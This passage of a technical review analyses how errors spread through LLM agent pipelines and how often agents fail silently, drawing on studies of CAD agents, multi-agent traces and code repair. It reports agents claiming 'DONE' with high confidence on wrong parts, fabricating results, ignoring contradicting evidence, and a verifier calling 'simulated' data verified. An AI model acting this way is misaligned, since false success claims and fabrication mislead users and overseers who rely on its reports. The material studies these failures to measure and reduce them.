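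The gap arises because an average of ratios heavily weights pairs with tiny upstream changes. If the fast LLM's output changes by 0.02 and the generator's varies by its usual 0.18, the ratio is 9, whether or not the upstream change had any effect. For the handoff from company search to generator, the choice of average changes the label. The average distances are 0.281 upstream and 0.178 downstream, and their ratio of 0.63 would make the handoff an absorber, but the published sensitivity of 1.505 makes it an amplifier.

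The public question-answering chain shows the problem more directly. It answers questions that require two documents by writing a search query, retrieving passages, writing another query, retrieving again and composing an answer. Nilayam and Nayak ran 500 questions three times each, for 1,500 pairs. The sensitivity from the initial query to the follow-up query is 3.230, the highest among the chain's direct handoffs. But even when the initial query and the passages it retrieved stayed the same, the follow-up query differed by 0.280 on average. When the initial query changed, the average was about 0.32, calculated from the published figures. Most of the apparent amplification therefore comes from the follow-up stage, which varies its query even when its input doesn't change.

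The results also depend on the search tool. The median ratio between the initial query and its passages was 0.864 with one retriever and 0.258 with BM25, which matches words. When Nilayam and Nayak switched retrievers, three of the chain's ten measured connections changed from amplifier to absorber or the reverse, and all three had sensitivities close to 1. Teams would need to remeasure these values after any large change to a prompt, model or search index.

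### Multiplying along a path

If a change doubles at one handoff and halves at the next, it should end at its original size. Nilayam and Nayak generalise this into a product rule, which estimates the sensitivity between distant stages by multiplying the sensitivities of the handoffs between them. They report that the rule agrees with direct measurements to within about 4% in System P, and conclude that interactions between stages are negligible there.

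Their published values allow a wider test.

| Path | Product | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|
| System P: rewriter → retrieval → composer | 1.128 × 0.313 = 0.353 | 0.366 |
| System P: signal analysis → planner → composer | 0.857 × 1.069 = 0.916 | 0.879 |
| System Q: company search → reranker → generator | 4.092 × 0.341 = 1.40 | 1.505 |
| System Q: fast LLM → reranker → generator | 9.018 × 0.341 = 3.08 | 3.039 |
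| System Q: fast LLM → company search → reranker | 3.635 × 4.092 = 14.9 | 9.018 |
| System Q: slow LLM → company search → reranker | 3.418 × 4.092 = 14.0 | 5.982 |
| Public chain: initial query → answer, through all stages | 1.369 × 0.823 × 1.049 × 0.282 = 0.33 | 1.189 |

The rule works well in four rows and badly in three. It overestimates the path from the slow LLM to the reranker by a factor of more than two. It underestimates by a factor of 3.6 on the public chain, which should suit the rule best because it has no branches.

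For a single pair of runs, the rule is exact as long as the middle stage changed, because its distance cancels out:

(retrieval / rewriter) × (composer / retrieval) = composer / rewriter

However, the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the ratios are uncorrelated. Suppose a search stage multiplies changes by 0.5 in 90% of pairs and by 6 in the rest, for an average of 1.05. The writing stage multiplies small changes by 0.2 and large ones by 2, for an average of 0.38. Multiplying the averages gives 0.40. The true average is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.29, because the writing stage further enlarges the changes that the search stage has already enlarged. A team that multiplied the averages would consider this pipeline stable and miss the one pair in ten in which the change grows 12-fold.

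Random variation can cause the opposite error. If the company search happens to return very different results in two runs, the ratio into that stage is high and the ratio out of it is low. Multiplying separate averages does not account for this pattern, which may explain why the products for System Q are too large.

The product of the chain's ratios is probably too small because each ratio leaves out pairs with no upstream change. The initial query changed in 1,344 pairs, but the passages it retrieved changed in only 808. The follow-up query could still vary in the other 536 pairs, which raise the end-to-end sensitivity but don't count towards the ratio between the passages and the follow-up query.

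Even the close agreement in System P is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the rewriter can affect the composer through three paths and a real test should combine them. The products are 0.353 through retrieval, 0.318 through the planner, and 0.356 through retrieval and then the planner. Each is close to the sensitivity measured end to end, 0.366, but if the effects simply added up, the total would be 1.03. That total is probably too high because each published ratio already includes influence from other paths. When the retrieved fragments change, the plan often changes too, so the ratio from retrieval to composer also includes the plan's effect on the reply. Nilayam and Nayak describe a regression that would separate the influence of several upstream stages, and they acknowledge that their test doesn't cover paths that split and rejoin. *From Local Errors to System Failures*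 (2026), a later model of errors spreading between agents, replaces the single product with a sum over propagation steps.

Singh and Pawar's product of escape probabilities failed because it also combined averages that didn't describe the cases reaching each stage.

### When a small change alters the path

Some changes affect which stages run as well as what they produce. System P's planner can skip retrieval, add a web search or repeat a step. The assistant followed a different path in 12.9% of the ordinary pairs, while in 76.3% only the content changed. The public chain always runs the same stages in the same order.

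A stage's bifurcation threshold is the smallest change in its output that alters the pipeline's path. It is a property of the pipeline, not a value someone sets, as an alarm threshold is. Nilayam and Nayak estimated it from ordinary runs and from runs in which they deliberately altered a stage's output. In the ordinary runs, the threshold was 0.102 for the planner and zero for every other stage. A threshold of zero means that the path sometimes changed even when the stage's output was identical, so something else must have caused the change. It doesn't mean that the stage is extremely sensitive. The planner was therefore the immediate source of the changes.

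For deliberate changes to the rewriter, the estimated threshold is about 0.25. The researchers found no changes of path below that value, but they had little data there because swapping the rewriter's prompt for another version typically changed its output by about 0.7 and rarely by less than 0.4. If only ten pairs fell below 0.25 and none changed path, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. They therefore call 0.25 an upper bound. They also describe a typical case near the boundary in which the rewriter's output changes by about 0.225, which suggests that the true threshold is lower. A minimum also depends on a single pair of runs and can only fall as a team collects more pairs, so it makes a poor safety limit.

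They also forced other changes in System P and recorded how often the path changed.

| Forced change | Runs with a different path | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompt for the rewriter | 37.5% | New search results tipped the planner into another category |
| Wrong message type | 36.5% | The planner read the wrong type directly |
| Retrieved context marked as sufficient | 63.4% | The assistant skipped retrieval |
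| Web search marked as certainly needed | 75.9% | The assistant added a web search |

The new rewriter prompt and the wrong message type changed the path about equally often but in different ways. In the typical rewriter case near the boundary, the distance grew from about 0.225 at the rewriter to 0.367 at retrieval, then fell to 0.01 at the planner, where a single category had changed. With the wrong message type, the planner's output changed by about 0.27 and the composer's by about 0.53. An alarm on the planner's distance could therefore catch the wrong message type but miss the rewriter's effect.

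The value of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the weighting described earlier, which should make the distance much larger when the routing category changes. Either the category had very little weight in that calculation or most of the averaged pairs didn't include the change.

The two problems also need different remedies. A check on the message type would not stabilize search results. To reduce that instability, System P's team had the rewriter produce several versions of each query and merged the results, so that no single wording could determine the evidence. The team also gave the composer a mixed reply type for borderline cases, so that a change of category no longer led to a completely different answer.

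It is unclear how much of the 37.5% the forced changes caused. Nilayam and Nayak compare it with the 12.9% in ordinary runs and conclude that the rewriter's changes make the assistant take other paths. But they tested the forced changes on 115 messages chosen because the assistant was already close to a different decision. Those messages would probably have changed path more often than average even without the forced changes. Rerunning the same messages unaltered would give the right baseline.

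### A difference is not an error

Hiller and colleagues took their untouched run to be correct, so they could treat every difference as an error. QUIVER has no correct run to compare with, and a large distance may come from a harmless rewording or from a stage correcting an earlier mistake. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes at a handoff, all of which can produce the same distance: the receiving agent may pass on an error, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. If two runs make the same mistake, the distance is zero, so a pipeline that always takes its revenue figure from the preliminary press release looks stable.

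Text distances are especially unreliable. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a production guard that raises an alarm when the cosine distance between two instructions exceeds 0.4. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a distance of only 0.04, and the guard missed all 56 harmful edits. The paper also compared natural reversals of 20 statements with faithful rewordings, using nine embedding set-ups. The reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons, because a reversal often changes a single word while a rewording changes most of them. QUIVER uses a different embedding model, so these values may not carry over, but its text distances could have the same weakness.

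The revenue example shows how this can mislead. Changing $436 million to $426 million gives a distance of 0.023. The growth rate then falls from 9% to 6.5%, a distance of 0.28, so the calculation stage amplifies the change about twelvefold. The writing stage produces the same sentence with a different number. If the distance between the two sentences is 0.03, the ratio is about 0.1, and QUIVER would label the writing stage a strong absorber even though the error reaches the reader intact.

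Comparing outputs with reference answers brings the method closer to measuring error, but only if the references are current. Nilayam and Nayak did this for System P and found an average distance of 0.900 at the retrieval stage. The team had raised the number of retrieved fragments from 10 to 20 without updating the reference set, so the comparison penalised the assistant for fragments that the references could not contain.

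A successful change to System Q also depended on a separate quality test. The reranker varied more than any other stage, with an average distance of 0.538, but only about a third of a typical change carried over to the generator. This suggested that the reranker added instability without much benefit. When the team tried removing it, answers got no worse, became more consistent and arrived sooner. The distances alone couldn't have justified removing the reranker, because one that supplied essential documents in a varying order might have produced the same figures.

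### Adding correctness, detection and confidence

QUIVER's measurements bear mainly on the second factor of cascade risk, the probability that the final output is wrong given an early error. They show where a change could reach the final output and where it could alter the path, but judging whether the new output is wrong requires an answer key. Suppose that 100 runs would all end correctly without an early error, and that two kinds of error each send 37 of them down a different path while the other 63 stay right. If 35 of the diverted runs still end correctly after one kind of error but only 10 do after the other, the marginal effects are 2 and 27 percentage points.

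*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) defines stage sensitivity, a measure that accounts for correctness, as the share of wrong answers in the normal pipeline minus the share after changing one stage. Replacing a bad stage with a better one should give a positive value. If the change plants an error instead, the value should be negative, and its size is the error's marginal effect. According to the paper, even a large value doesn't mean that stage is the only cause of the errors, since changing it also changes everything downstream.

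A team could add QUIVER's logs to a paired error-injection test like Gurram's and record whether each final answer was right, whether a check flagged it and how confidently the assistant stated it. That would cover every factor except the rate of early errors.

A stage's influence on the final output can't substitute for that rate. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear model to runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, to predict how much the final output would change if a stage lost its input. Among the stages where failures began, influence averaged about 0.5, but many stages scored below 0.3 and a few exceeded 1.0. Failures therefore don't always begin at the stages with the most influence.

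Models of how changes spread can still help locate errors when correct runs are available. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on correct runs, then looked for the stage whose deviation best explained a failure. On a set of tool-use tasks, their method identified the faulty step in 37.5% of cases, compared with 27.6% for a version that ignored the links between stages and 16.5% for the best of three methods using GPT-5.5.

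## Design agents that report success on wrong parts

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) records correctness and stated confidence, which QUIVER leaves out, for language-model agents that do computer-aided design (CAD). An agent reads the specification of a mechanical part, writes code that builds it and says whether it meets the specification. A program then measures the part. Rodrigues and colleagues planted no errors and didn't trace mistakes to the stage where they arose, so the study measures the overall rate of silent failure, not cascade risk.

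### From specification to measured part

The 13 tasks range from a washer to a bracket with holes in two directions, and two of them ask for changes to existing code. The agents write Python for build123d, an open library that constructs solid shapes. The grader, which uses no language model, runs the code and measures the resulting solid to check its dimensions, volume and centre of mass, and the number, position and depth of its holes. The 13 tasks have 122 checks in total, and a part must pass every check for its task.

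Rodrigues and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **Single attempt.** The model writes the code once and never sees the result.
- **Measurement loop.** After each version, the model receives measurements of the part and can revise the code. It never sees the grader's tolerances or verdict. If it claims success in the same message as new code, the system rejects the claim until the model has seen measurements of that code.
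- **Planner, coder and checker.** One agent plans the part, a second writes the code, and a third compares the measurements with the specification and either approves the part or sends it back. The same model plays all three roles, so the checker is a separate stage but not a separate model.

In the first two arrangements, the agent claims success by writing "DONE" with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the third, the checker's approval counts as the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each tried every task three times in each arrangement, which gives 156 attempts per arrangement.

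An attempt counts as a silent failure if the code produces a valid solid, the agent claims success, and the part fails at least one check. If the code crashes or produces no valid solid, the failure is not silent, even if the agent wrote "DONE", because the user has no part to mistake for a good one. The definition sets no minimum confidence, so hesitant claims of success also count.

### Claim rate and claim precision

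The claim rate is the share of attempts in which the agent claims success, and claim precision is the share of those claims that are right. The counts in the first five rows follow from the published totals.

| | Single attempt | Measurement loop | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and claimed | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Correct but not claimed | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong and claimed (silent failure) | 22 | 5 | 4 |
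| Wrong but not claimed | 0 | 22 | 3 |
| No valid part | 34 | 8 | 53 |
| Success rate | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Claim rate | 98.1% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Claim precision | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Silent failures, share of attempts | 14.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

Models that made a single attempt claimed success almost every time, so their claim precision is about the same as their success rate. Of their 55 false claims, 33 were for code that produced no valid part, a failure a user would soon notice. When the code did produce a valid part, 98 of 120 claims (82%) were right.

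The checker pipeline's 95.5% precision is weak evidence that the checker works well, because only seven attempts ended with a valid but wrong part, and the checker approved four of them. It also withheld approval from 11 correct parts. The pipeline had few silent failures largely because it finished fewer parts, with 53 attempts producing no valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues explain that the coder received the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements and crashed more often. These final counts don't include other errors the checker may have caught in earlier rounds.

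In the measurement loop, the agents made no claim for 22 of the 27 parts that were valid but wrong, though some may have run out of turns. The loop had one more silent failure than the checker pipeline but produced 36 more correct parts with a claim. For these tasks, the loop is the better choice unless a silent failure is extremely harmful.

Agents that report success less often are not necessarily right more often when they do. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web agents on deliberately altered sites. Four of six text-based agents signalled completion in 99 to 100% of runs, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 signalled completion in about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those had failed. Their claims were therefore no more reliable than those of the better agents that almost always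 claimed success.

### Measuring before claiming

The measurement loop combines feedback with a rule about when the agent may claim success. To separate the two, Rodrigues and colleagues reran the loop with the same feedback but let agents claim success for code whose measurements they hadn't seen. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, claim precision fell from 96.0% to 67.6%, and the success rate fell to 64.1%, the same as for a single attempt. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rule. The rise in silent failures could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the fall in precision is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. For two of the four models, they ran the comparison three months later.

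An agent may see the measurements and still not act on them. DeepSeek V3.2 built a bushing with a bore 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. The feedback gave the 15 mm depth, and the agent noted in its last message that the bore was half the required length, but it still ended with "DONE" and a confidence of 0.60.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar pattern in simulated customer service. Agents falsely claimed to have completed the task in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones, but in only 3% of failed telecom ones, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the customer's ability to check caused the lower rate. Advani also found that a language model reading the transcript was a poor substitute for checking the result, because confident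 closing messages misled it.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − mean confidence|

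Suppose an agent builds 100 parts. It states a confidence of 0.95 for 60 of them, and 45 (75%) are right. It states 0.70 for the other 40, and 28 (70%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

For single attempts, the ECE was 0.324. Mean confidence was 0.97 and the success rate was 64.1%, a gap of about 0.33, so almost all of the calibration error is general overconfidence. But both the ECE and the success rate count the 34 attempts that produced no valid part as wrong answers. Of the 122 valid parts, 100 (82%) were correct, so the gap for valid parts would be only about 0.15 if the agents were equally confident about them. The ECE therefore combines overconfidence about valid but wrong parts, which could deceive a user, with overconfidence about code that didn't work.

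The ECE fell to 0.091 in the measurement loop and 0.110 in the checker pipeline. But a low ECE doesn't mean confidence helps find errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a system can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its average accuracy. An agent that stated 0.641 for every attempt would have an ECE of almost zero, but its confidence would not indicate which parts were wrong.

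The choice of bins can also affect ECE, because models tend to repeat a few high confidence values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's ECE on one set of questions changed by about 13% when the number of bins went from 10 to 20. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore prefer AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the checker pipeline, AUROC was at least 0.93 for three models but only 0.55 for Qwen3.7-Max, which stated a confidence of about 1 whatever the outcome. Most failures in that pipeline had no valid part, which makes them easy to recognise. Among valid parts alone, AUROC was 0.68, based on only seven wrong parts.

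### What a confidence cutoff could catch

The 31 silent failures across the three arrangements had a mean confidence of 0.93. The lowest was 0.60, for the bushing, so a rule that held back parts with confidence below 0.60 would have caught none of them.

Rodrigues and colleagues don't report how many silent failures a higher cutoff would catch, but the mean and minimum confidence limit the possible number. Even allowing for rounding, the 31 confidences fall short of 1 by at most 2.3 in total. The bushing accounts for 0.4 of that, leaving 1.9 for the other 30 parts. Each part below 0.80 would account for more than 0.2, so at most nine of those 30 can be below 0.80. A cutoff of 0.80 would therefore catch between one and ten of the 31 silent failures. Likewise, a cutoff of 0.90 would catch between one and 20. The released records could be used to count the exact numbers, and how many correct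 parts each cutoff would hold back.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that a coding agent's finished code was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of the solutions were correct, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when 22% were correct. Across the three models, 72% of estimates for failed solutions were 70% or higher, so a cutoff at that level would miss most failures. Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced that share from 72% to 45%.

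For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered confidence in right and wrong solutions about equally. Rescaling its original estimates to fit the observed success rate reduced the ECE even further, to 0.01, but didn't change their order. Their AUROC therefore stayed at 0.58, which made them nearly useless for telling good code from bad. Confidence may still be useful as one input to a run-time alarm, or with a threshold fitted to held-out data.

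### Errors the first grader missed

Partway through the study, Rodrigues and colleagues found that their grader was too lenient. They added checks, including ones for hole depth and feature position, and regraded 519 stored attempts. These included older runs and a fifth model, so the totals differ from those above. The stricter grader changed 18 passes to failures and no failures to passes. Of these 18, 17 were silent failures, or 35% of the 48 silent failures in the regraded set. One was an 8 mm thick plate with four holes only 5 mm deep, an error that only the new depth check caught.

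The original grader had an escape probability of 35% for silent failures when measured against the stricter grader. The stricter grader may also miss errors, because it tests only the properties that somebody thought to include.

The tolerances mattered much less. Halving all of them changed no verdicts in the main study, and doubling them turned only two of the 22 single-attempt silent failures into passes, so most of the errors were well outside tolerance. The parts had missing features or holes in the wrong place, and these errors went undetected because the agent claimed success without a suitable check.

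### A bracket with two correct answers

A mechanical engineer, also a co-author, then judged 81 valid parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample included all 31 silent failures from the main study. The engineer and the grader disagreed on 14 parts, 10 of which were versions of the same L-shaped bracket.

The specification required a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The grader counted the wall as part of the 40 mm. The engineer added the wall to the 40 mm, for a total depth of 48 mm, and so passed nine of the 13 brackets that the grader had counted as silent failures. The engineer also passed three of the 18 silent failures on the other tasks. Accepting the engineer's passes would reduce the number of silent failures from 31 to 19.

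Without the bracket task, 144 single attempts produced 16 silent failures, the measurement loop produced two, and the checker pipeline produced none. All four of the checker pipeline's silent failures were therefore brackets, and some of them may have been correct under the other reading. The two arrangements with measurements have an advantage under either reading, but the exact silent-failure rates depend on which reading is used.

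The audit provides much less evidence about wrong parts that the grader passed. The engineer saw only 25 of the 317 passes, and at most 24 of those were from other tasks. None of them was wrong, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrong parts among passes could still be nearly 12%. If that rate applied to all 317 passes, about 37 wrong parts would have gone unnoticed, more than the 31 silent failures the study found.

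### Estimating undetected error with an imperfect answer key

A grader's two kinds of error push the estimate in opposite directions. If it passes a wrong output, a silent failure goes uncounted. If it fails a correct output, the system appears to have made an error that nobody caught. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978 that accounts for both. Applied to the share of claimed outputs that are wrong, it gives:

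measured rate = true rate × c + (1 − true rate) × f

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

Here c is the grader's catch rate and f is its false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claimed parts (2%) are wrong, and the grader catches 65% of them but also fails 2% of the correct parts. It will flag about 13 wrong parts and 20 correct ones, for a measured rate of 3.3%, so most of the apparent silent failures are the grader's mistakes. With no false alarms, the same grader would report only 1.3%.

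The correction recovers the true 2% if c and f are known exactly. But a team that believed f was 1% would get 3.5%, and a team that believed f was 3% would get 0.4%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false positives dominate the bias when the measured event is rare. A team estimating a low rate of silent failure therefore has to check many correct outputs to measure f, as well as look for errors the grader missed.

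False failures can be common:

- Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.
- Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 152 apparent failures on three sets of physics questions. Only four were genuine model errors.
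- Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that a public leaderboard had graded only 51% of one agent's runs and stored the rest as failures. Grading them raised its accuracy from 30% to 43%.

These reviews concentrated on recorded failures, so they can't show how often graders pass wrong answers.

Applying the same correction to every arrangement may also make comparisons between them wrong. In the CAD study, the feedback to the agents and the grader's verdicts came from the same measurements. An agent in the loop can fix errors that the measurements reveal, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones the grader misses too. If the measuring program reported a blind hole as going all the way through, the agent would claim success and the grader would pass the part. The grader therefore probably catches a smaller share of errors from the loop than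 from single attempts, and the drop in silent failures from 22 to 5 may overstate the improvement.

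## Agent failures that nobody planted

Rodrigues and colleagues counted silent failures but did not trace the mistakes that caused them. In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues traced the mistakes in 95 failed runs, all by systems of several cooperating agents. Nobody had planted the errors, so the researchers had to work out from the records where each run went wrong.

### Locating the first wrong belief

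Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts at questions that call for web searches and other tools. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, produced 29 of the 88. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts, produced the other 59. The remaining seven runs come from a mixed collection.

A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each record in full and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol. Its main job was to find the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. It had to tie every location to a specific step or line so that readers could check it. Each run had only one coder, so the study has no measure of agreement between coders.

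The only outside comparison is with the labels that people had already given the Who&When runs. Those labels mark the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. This step can come after the origin. For example, an agent might plan to take a company's revenue from a press release, then copy the wrong figure four steps later. The plan is the origin, but a person might label the copying as decisive because correcting the figure there would have kept the error out of the report.

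The origin Claude identified matched the decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs and fell within one step of it in 52. Where it came earlier, the median gap was three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs where it came later and found that in most, the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different fault had caused the failure.

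Agreement within one step was 66% for CaptainAgent and 45% for Magentic-One, but CaptainAgent's runs are much shorter, which makes chance agreement more likely. Two steps picked at random would be within one step of each other about 31% of the time in a typical nine-step CaptainAgent run, compared with about 9% in a typical 33-step Magentic-One run.

A reader can't tell from the record alone whether a step was decisive, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting a coding agent from intermediate steps of 47 failed runs, 331 times per run on average. If a step ruined the run, the agent's chance of success should drop there. It didn't drop at 66% of the steps that four LLM judges had labelled as the first mistake, or at five of the ten tested steps that a human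 had labelled.

Those steps could still have been harmful. If the agent makes the same mistake almost every time it reaches that point, its chance of success is already low just before the step.

### Where errors entered and how far they travelled

Wang and colleagues found that the median failure began 18% of the way through the run. That figure may be too early, because their protocol had the coder mark the earliest fault, and the coder knew that the run had failed. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also found early origins, with coding agents' failures typically beginning within the first few steps.

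In 58 of the 95 runs, the fault arose while an agent was planning or carrying out an action. Another 13 went wrong at the start, ten of them because a CaptainAgent manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task. The most common fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), in which an agent asserted a fact or result it had never obtained. Misread or dropped observations made up 11%.

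In the Who&When runs, the median distance from the origin to the final wrong output was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. The longest distance was 126 steps. Across all 95 runs, the error typically passed through five recorded points of reuse, and it could have been checked at each one. Correcting the error would not always have prevented the failure, because in 34 cases a second, independent fault also contributed.

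### Evidence that was available but not used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure.

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Not broken down; probably no agent saw it | 1 |
| The record contained no such evidence | 27 |

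Agents therefore left the evidence unused in 60 of the 68 runs (88%), which is 63% of all the failed runs.

The 63% combines two problems. In 41 runs, nothing shows that any agent compared the evidence with what it believed. In the other 19, an agent noticed the evidence but did not act on it. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. A check that rereads the sources might help in the 41 runs. The other 19 also need a rule that stops the run or changes the answer when a contradiction turns up.

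In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error arose. In the other 36, it appeared later, so it could have prompted a correction but could not have prevented the error.

Some agents may also have lost the chance to use it. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. About 16 of the 95 coded runs ended this way.

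Of the failed runs in the sample, 23 gave no answer, and in 29 an agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation at some point. The published totals imply that between 43 and 66 runs failed silently, ending in a wrong answer with no deviation flagged. Wang and colleagues did not record how confidently the systems stated their answers.

### One label with five origins

Claude also gave each run standard labels for its symptoms. It labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", meaning that a verifier approved something it should have rejected. The failures in those runs had five kinds of origin, and each kind calls for a different check.

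| Origin | Runs | What the verifier needed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The actual state of the files, pages or data behind the decision |
| Fabrication | 16 | The source of the claimed fact or result |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | The user's original request |
| Misread observation | 4 | The original page or tool output |
| Defective brief | 2 | Whether the request itself made sense |

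A team that saw only the label might add a second reviewer to compare each answer with the task description the agents received. That reviewer would miss all six corrupted handoffs, because the description itself was wrong. The exact split is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues found the kind of origin hardest to code and expect a human check to change some of these labels.

Claude also assessed which controls could have caught each error. It chose an independent judge that reads the unused evidence most often, in 74% of runs. This adds little to the finding that 72% of runs contained such evidence, and nobody reran the agents with the judge in place. Claude judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

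### Code repairs that pass their tests

In software, a passing test is evidence that a program does what the test asks, but it may reveal nothing about security. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for code that agents had presented as secure or repaired but that still contained a security flaw. They used four levels of verification:

- **Level 0:** the code has no syntax errors.
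- **Level 1:** it passes the available functional checks, including any tests.
- **Level 2:** Bandit, a scanner that inspects Python code without running it, reports no high-severity problem.
- **Level 3:** a program that scores risky patterns in the code from 0 to 100 gives it less than 15.

Code that passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3 became a candidate silent failure, and a researcher then read it.

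Seven agent frameworks, four with several agents and three with one, each attempted 150 tasks using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Of the 1,030 valid results, 252 were candidate failures. The researcher confirmed 170 of these, 131 as clear failures and 39 as partial ones, in which the agent had added an incomplete protection.

The confirmed cases make up 16.5% of valid results, or 12.7% without the partial ones. The share among results that passed levels 0 and 1 must be at least as high, but Bai and colleagues don't report how many passed. If only half did, a third of the code that passed its tests had a confirmed flaw.

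These counts are probably too low for the tasks tested, because the researcher read only the results that Bandit reported or that scored at least 15. The confirmed flaws had a mean score of only 11.4, so at least 41 of the 170 scored below 15 and were read only because Bandit reported them. Bandit can miss flaws, and any similar ones it missed would not have been counted. Reading a random sample of the unflagged results would give an estimate of how many there were.

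Errors in coding the cases seem to matter less for the total. A second researcher independently coded 35 cases and confirmed 26, while the first confirmed 27, although they disagreed about five. But 16.5% is not a lower limit for code repair in general, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to explore particular kinds of failure.

The most common problem, in 82 cases, was a missing protection. In 52 cases the agent added a new weakness, and in 36 its attempted protection was inadequate. In the systems with several agents, 87 of the 115 confirmed failures began in planning or design and got past a reviewing agent. For example, a plan might leave out a security requirement, and the reviewer would then check only whether the code matched the plan.

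The failures also cluster by task. On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks produced the same type of flaw, and these cases account for 107 of the 170. The overlap suggests a shared failure, but the frameworks all used the same model and nearly the same prompts, so the study can't establish whether the model, the prompts or something else was responsible.

### Why failed runs can't give the risk of failure

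About 63% of the failed runs in Wang and colleagues' records involved ignored evidence. Estimating cascade risk instead requires the probability that a run fails given an early error, which can't be calculated from records of failed runs alone.

Suppose two pipelines each produced 95 failed runs. In each pipeline, every failed run had an early error, and agents ignored evidence in 60 of them. The first pipeline also had 5 runs that ended correctly despite an early error, while the second had 905. The risk of failure after an early error is 95% in the first pipeline and 9.5% in the second, even though their failed runs could be identical.

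The same selection makes agents look worse at correcting errors than they are. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of Wang and colleagues' runs, and no response fully removed the error. But the protocol records only faults whose consequences reach the final failure, so it would almost never include one that the agents had fully removed. Bai and colleagues' finding that reviewers rarely caught the flaws has a similar weakness, because the 170 cases would not include a flaw that a reviewer caught and had corrected. Neither study shows what share of all errors was caught.

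Records that include successful runs come closer to measuring how often a mistake leads to failure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 solved and unsolved runs. Of the runs with a first mistake, 69.5% failed. The rate was about 28% for software engineering, where failing tests often expose a mistake, and 81% for computer use, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. It also leaves out mild errors, because a step counted as a mistake only if it led away from every path that could still solve the task. Roughly 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and are excluded too.

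Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, used a broader definition and found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 natural errors (52%) without help. Agents completed the task in 20.6% of runs in which they recovered from none of the recorded errors and in 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from all of them, so recovery was often not enough to complete the task.

### The additional runs needed

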